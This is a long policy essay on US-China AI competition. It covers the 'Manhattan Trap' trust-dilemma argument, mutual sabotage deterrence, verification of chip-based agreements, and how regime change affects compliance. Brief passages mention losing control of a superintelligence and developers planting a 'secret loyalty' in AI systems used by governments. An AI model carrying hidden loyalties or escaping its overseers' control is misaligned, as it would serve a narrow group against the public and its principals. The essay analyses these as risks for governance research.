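*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the plan of winning first. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. It argues that a race would be extremely dangerous under those assumptions.

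A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the leading state finished its AI project. Suppose China saw a 60% chance that an American project would leave it at Washington's mercy. Suppose also that attacking the data centres carried a 20% risk of a war that would be just as bad and, if no war followed, a 50% chance of failing to stop the project. Attacking would cut China's total risk of disaster from 60% to 44%. If China put the original danger at 25%, the same attack would raise its total risk to 30%. China's decision would therefore depend on how dangerous it believed the project to be, even if it was mistaken.

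Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a race to avoid this danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader might keep its progress secret, but so many chips, power lines and employees would be hard to hide. Or rivals might think they could win, but then the race would have to be close, leaving no time to spare for safety. Good security makes the problem worse in one respect, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

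They also warn of two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. Researchers might lose control of the system, especially if it improved as fast as a decisive advantage would require. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might not save American democracy.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state wants to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

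| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that the other will too, so cooperation would need very little trust. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required chance would be 50%. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The central disagreement is therefore over how much a government would value winning the race, and Katzke and Futerman's numbers set that value very low.

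Even so, their reasoning shows how verification could change a frightened government's decision. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they care only about national survival, they will build it. They would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%. In September 2026, Bessent objected to a pause on similar grounds: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

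Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. This is one of the weaker steps in their argument, because the same data centres can train a new model or serve customers.

### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that the danger of attack could create stability. They describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each great power deters the others from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, through means ranging from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state might resort to sabotage because a rival's project would endanger it whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it.

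One proposed bargain requires no signed agreement. Each state gives up its bid for dominance in return for some safety from the others' bids, and any state that feels threatened can punish a violation. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it would therefore sabotage the project or threaten to, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

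It also separates the prediction that threats would stop a lone American project from the recommendation to try to create such a standoff. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, because a standoff that usually prevents war could still fail disastrously. Without inspections, a government might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or fail to notice a real one. It might also overestimate how much damage its hackers had done.

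Defenders reply that the risk of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it, and that a known threat is safer than a surprise attack. They hope the threat will lead the United States and China to develop AI slowly together. For that to work, each side would need to see enough of the other's projects to know when the threat was no longer necessary, so deterrence may need some of the transparency that a formal agreement would provide.

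### What China proposes, and what it objects to

China's plan is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. China has presented it mainly as a place to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. Members would get technology and a say in the rules, while China would gain influence over international standards. The plan is closer to a development forum than to an arms control treaty, so members would have few commitments to break or enforce.

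The United States could object that China wants to write the rules for everyone else, and China could reply that the American-led coalitions would do the same. A broad organisation might last because it demands little of its members, but it would not stop either country from racing unless members later added limits and a way to check compliance.

Chinese officials fear that a safety agreement could be another way to hold their country back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned of this before the September 2026 talks, according to The Korea Times. In July, Xi had opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear cooperation. The counterpart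 replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would put the same cap on new training in the United States and China, but each government could see that cap as a concession to the other. Both countries would keep their existing models, and the American ones are better, so China would lose its chance to catch up. The United States would lose its chance to move further ahead, which is why Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks.

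American negotiators may also overestimate how much China wants to win the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. If so, China would give up less by promising not to race than Americans suppose. But it would have less reason to accept inspections and a permanent disadvantage in exchange for an American promise to stop.

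### How the proposals handle a shift in power

| Proposal | Who would punish cheating | What happens when power shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | The coalition, though only the United States and China could do much to each other | Limits on training and research slow any shift, but a secret discovery could still cause one |
| Shared warning signs | Each government, by raising the cost of cheating or resuming development | Power can shift freely until a sign appears, and the pause may then preserve the leader's advantage |
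| Throttling for pacing | The United States, through chip supplies | American leverage falls as China replaces foreign chips |
| Technology for restraint | The follower by racing again, the leader by ending its help | Sharing keeps the gap small enough for the follower's threat to matter |
| Democratic coalition first | The coalition, by withholding chips and benefits | The plan deliberately creates a shift, after which others depend on the winner's promises |
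| Mutual sabotage | Any state that feels threatened | Threats prevent a shift only while each state can find and damage the other's projects |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Nobody | Members have no agreed response |

Sharing technology is the only proposal that deals with a growing lead by giving the follower more power to respond. But if the gap stays at 12 months permanently, China remains in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. The leader could share faster and let the gap close, but *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that is also dangerous, because there is less time to respond to a secret advance when rivals are at the same level.

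## How far does evidence about states carry over to compute-based agreements?

No government has yet enforced a limit on AI through chips, so predictions about such agreements have to draw on the record of wars, alliances and treaties. How well that record applies depends on which part of the condition for compliance it concerns. Some of it carries over well, since a government that can silence witnesses can hide a data centre much as it could hide a weapons laboratory. Other parts carry over badly, because a chip designed to stop working when its licence expires will do so whatever its owner intends.

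### Time horizon

If chips only verified compliance, each new leader would be free to leave the agreement, so the research on changes of government should apply almost unchanged. In that research, democracies were more likely than autocracies to keep their alliances when a leader with different supporters took office, though such changes were rare in stable autocracies.

Rules that chips enforce, and that change only when every party signs, would bind the next leader as well as the present one. Petrie and colleagues expect that smaller states could then trust stronger states' promises more. But a state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing some without the controls. Its leader's patience would then mainly affect how much the state spent on producing them.

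The hardware would also come too late to help at first. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would not be widespread before mid-2032, after at least one American presidential election. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concludes that without such hardware, great powers would comply with an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but Finke considers it uncertain whether they would.

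### Detection lag

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about 14 years, partly because nobody inside the country could safely report it. Monitors on declared chips would shorten the time it takes to discover a violation in both open and closed states, if a foreign or joint body received the readings. A government that wanted to cheat would then use a hidden site instead.

A hidden site would probably be smaller, so a state would gain less by cheating there. In the earlier numerical example, cheating is worth 5 and the agreement fails once the lag exceeds six periods. If cheating at a small hidden site is worth 4, the agreement survives a lag of up to ten periods. Monitoring declared chips can therefore help even if it doesn't speed up the discovery of hidden ones. The evidence about state secrecy still applies to those hidden sites.

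Research progress is also hard to monitor. Tom Davidson, who studies the governance of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, told Gultasli in the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that outsiders can watch a data centre go up over many months. But a company can improve its algorithms on the chips it already has, he said, and few people outside would know. A monitor could record how hard the chips had worked, but that record would not show what the researchers had learned.

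### Gains from cheating

Political scientists who study war and audience costs find that a leader's gain from breaking a promise depends partly on whom he has to please at home. Hardware could reduce that gain by leaving a ruler who cheats with fewer chips, but it could not change how much he wants to win. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a government that values winning three times as much as the agreement, and has an even chance of winning if it cheats first, will cheat unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above a third.

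Hardware could also affect the political penalty for cheating. A signed record from a data centre would be easier to publish than the secret intelligence on Russia's banned missile, and harder to dismiss. American journalists and opposition politicians could use such a record against a president, while Chinese censors could keep it from most of the public. Better evidence might therefore widen the difference between the penalties that leaders face in the two political systems.

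### Willingness to punish

Governments often respond slowly to cheating even when they know about it, as the United States did with the Russian missile. Expiring chip licences would reverse the default, because the victim could punish a violation by letting the licences lapse and would have to sign a renewal to forgive it. This could matter a great deal, because a state is more tempted to cheat if it doubts that its rival will respond.

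*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and describes "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two sides. Nobody has built one, and both governments would have to believe that the other could not tamper with it. Neither bots nor licences would do much against a country that made its own chips without the controls. The victim would again have to choose between sanctions, racing and doing nothing, and domestic politics would influence its choice.

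| Quantity | Evidence about states | What hardware could change | What it would leave alone | How well the evidence carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Democratic commitments survive new leaders better, but stable autocracies have fewer changes of ruling group | Jointly signed rules would bind the next leader too | The option of making chips without controls | Well if chips only verify, less well if they enforce |
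| Detection lag | Closed states can hide programmes for longer | Faster detection at declared sites under any regime | Hidden chips, new algorithms and frightened witnesses | Poorly for declared sites, well for hidden ones |
| Gains from cheating | They depend on whom a leader needs to please and who can punish him | Smaller gains, and better proof for a leader's critics | How much a ruler values a lead in AI | Fairly well |
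| Willingness to punish | Known violations can go unpunished for years | Licences that lapse unless the other side renews them | How to punish a state that makes its own chips | Poorly while licences work, well once they fail |

### Companies as parties

Studies of alliances examine whether a government did what it promised. In an AI agreement, a government would mostly be promising that its companies would stay within the agreed limits, since they own many of the chips and employ most of the researchers. A company could exceed those limits without telling its government. If a country had five leading developers and each had a 2% chance of doing so each year, the annual chance of at least one violation would be almost 10%. The other country would then have to judge whether the government had ordered the violation, and research on broken alliances offers little help with that.

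Companies would also have a financial interest in how the agreement ended. Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. If the agreement had a fixed end date and companies expected it to lapse, they could spend the years before then preparing to race. The decision on renewal would give lobbyists an obvious target. Other groups might try to keep limits that were no longer useful. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether, so governments have little experience of writing them.

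Davidson also says in his interview with Gultasli that companies might keep their best systems to themselves and use them to speed up their own research. Other governments could then learn less from published models about how far ahead a country was, and a state could gain a large lead without its rival noticing.

### Two rivals and a fast technology

The statistical studies average over hundreds or thousands of pairs of states, but a bargain over frontier AI depends mainly on one pair, the United States and China. Even a reliable average doesn't show whether that pair is typical. With so few leading states, researchers also can't wait for many AI agreements to succeed or fail before drawing conclusions.

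AI capabilities can change too quickly for the evidence about states to capture. Finke uses an Epoch AI estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. Much of the data on conflict and political systems has one entry per year for each country or pair of countries, so a seven-month lead could disappear and open up again between two entries.

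Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because developers have built a large data centre in about that time, and a signatory may need to respond if a country outside the agreement starts one. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 70% of notice periods were longer than that. A short period gives the partner less time to prepare, and four months is already more than half of the American lead in AI.

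Davidson told Gultasli that he sees about a 50% chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years, meaning a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks such a loop might fit ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a developer could gain a lead equal to today's seven months in about three weeks, and a four-month notice period would see more than three years of progress at the present rate. His estimate is a personal judgement, and he accepts that bottlenecks might slow the process.

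He worries that democracies would struggle in such a period because their legislatures and courts would still take as long to decide as they do now. Giving one leader more power would speed up decisions but would be obviously dangerous. He would prefer to let AI systems negotiate for governments, with people making the final decision. If he is right about the pace, slow procedures could handicap a democracy more in enforcing an agreement than they did in any of the cases researchers have studied.

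### Regimes that change during an agreement

Most of the comparisons so far treat each country's political system as fixed. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic, together about a third of the 179 countries in the data. A partner's political system may therefore be different ten years after it signs an agreement.

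The United States changed most in 2025. V-Dem's experts lowered its score for liberal democracy from 0.75 to 0.57, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. Hungary under Viktor Orbán took more than four years to decline as far. Nord and colleagues now class the United States as an electoral democracy. The score for the courts' power to constrain the president fell from 0.90 to 0.84, much less than the score for Congress.

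These scores are uncertain. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025, though even the top of that range is well below the previous year's estimate. The ratings of American elections are still based on the 2024 vote, so they do not yet reflect the 2026 midterms.

Other organisations rate the United States differently. According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026), Freedom House gives it 81 points out of 100 and still calls it free, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. Academics disagree about the merits of such ratings. The Polity project, which supplied data for many older studies of war, said in January 2025 that the United States was no longer a democracy.

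The choice of rating can change what the research predicts. V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy and China as an autocracy, the combination that cooperated least readily in Leeds's study. A researcher who used Polity might no longer classify them that way and would then predict something different, even though neither government had changed its behaviour. It is therefore safer to ask who could stop a leader from breaking a particular agreement than to rely on a label.

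### How AI could change political systems

AI may help some rulers to stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of unrest across China with police purchases of facial recognition. Police forces bought more of it in the three months after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they looked at weather in which unrest is usually more common. Where the police already had one standard deviation more of the technology, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by half or more. Purchases by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run areas.

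The main estimate for facial recognition alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it passes in some versions of the test. Beraja and colleagues also say they are not claiming that AI is the main source of China's stability. Carrozza and colleagues point to the 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns, which spread across China despite heavy surveillance and censorship. Both accounts can be right if the technology prevents some protests while the total still rises.

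Beraja and colleagues also found that companies benefited from this demand. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software products than it otherwise would have. It was also about three times as likely to have begun exporting. A company that depends on the police for growth is unlikely to report its government's violations to foreign inspectors.

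AI surveillance might make a ruler a more patient partner by making him more secure, but it may also raise his payoff from cheating, because a lead in AI would help him keep power. Suppose a ruler gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.95 but cares only about the years he remains in office. If he has a 10% chance of losing power each year, the agreement in the numerical example survives a lag of up to four years. If surveillance halves that risk, the limit rises to six. But if his payoff from cheating also rises from 5 to 7, the limit falls to three years, lower than it was without surveillance.

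*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a related danger to democracies. Someone trying to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal to one leader. A developer could also hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government later used, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. None of this has happened, and the paper warns about what more advanced AI might allow.

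von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, adds a slower route. He reviews research which holds that rulers extended voting rights partly because they needed citizens as soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers. If machines did that work, rulers would have less reason to share power. This depends on a contested account of why democracy spread, and on a degree of automation that no country has reached.

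An autocracy could become harder to change too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Such a regime might be a predictable partner, but if it cheated, nobody in the country could restore cooperation by removing the leader responsible.

### What would happen to the agreement and the chips?

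A treaty normally binds a country even after its political system changes. As Finke explains, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave because of changed circumstances only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations.

Hungary tested this rule. In 1977, when communist parties ruled both countries, it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 and later cited the political changes as one reason for ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1997 and confirmed that Hungary was still bound by the treaty, but Hungary never completed its main dam.

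Hardware also stays behind when a government falls. The United States sold the shah of Iran 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution, then cut off the supply of parts, but the new regime kept some of them flying for more than 40 years. If revolutionaries took over a Gulf monarchy, they would inherit its American chips. Expiring licences would let Washington disable those chips, which it could not do with the aircraft. Without such licences, the chips would keep working but lose much of their value as better ones appeared.

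The new rulers would also inherit any power their country had to license chips, and could use it to shut down the computers of companies and universities that opposed them. Carrozza and colleagues observe that once a country has connected a surveillance network to its identity records, the network is hard to remove, whoever governs. Controls built into chips could last in the same way, so governments would have to consider who might operate them next.

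Foreign partners could refuse to renew licences after a coup, but this would change the purpose of the agreement. China or Saudi Arabia would be reluctant to sign if the United States could use a limit on AI to reward or punish changes of government. A clause that lets each side leave after a change of regime would be less threatening, because it would not let one side switch off the other's chips. The two sides would still have to agree on what counted as a change, and American raters already disagree about their own country.

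### How to test the transfer

Governments could gather better evidence before they rely on a demanding agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, to compare ways of checking a 1974 limit on underground tests. The treaty that set the limit took effect in 1990, with new verification rules.

A pilot AI inspection scheme could measure the detection lag directly. The United States and China could each open a data centre to foreign inspectors. Each host would then start an oversized training run without telling the inspectors the date, and both governments would record how long the inspectors took to find it. They could repeat the exercise in each country at a small site missing from the official list. If the delays were similar at the open data centres but much longer at China's unlisted site than at the American one, that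 would suggest that political secrecy mattered even when the hardware worked.

Chip exports offer a second test, because suppliers can put the same tracking functions into chips for democratic and non-democratic countries. If 2% of chips went missing in one group and 4% in the other, researchers would need about 1,140 chips in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because smugglers steal chips in batches. They would also have to allow for distance from China and the price smugglers could get.

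National rules could also provide evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in domestic regulation, starting with risk assessments and later adding usage reports and data-centre audits. If China required similar reports, researchers could compare how often audits in each country contradicted what companies had declared.

Small agreements are informative only if keeping them requires some sacrifice. The incident channel between the United States and China could meet that condition if both governments had to report serious failures within a fixed time. Years of routine messages would reveal little about either government. Researchers would learn more from how quickly each government reported embarrassing incidents, and from how many incidents the other side first learned about from the press.
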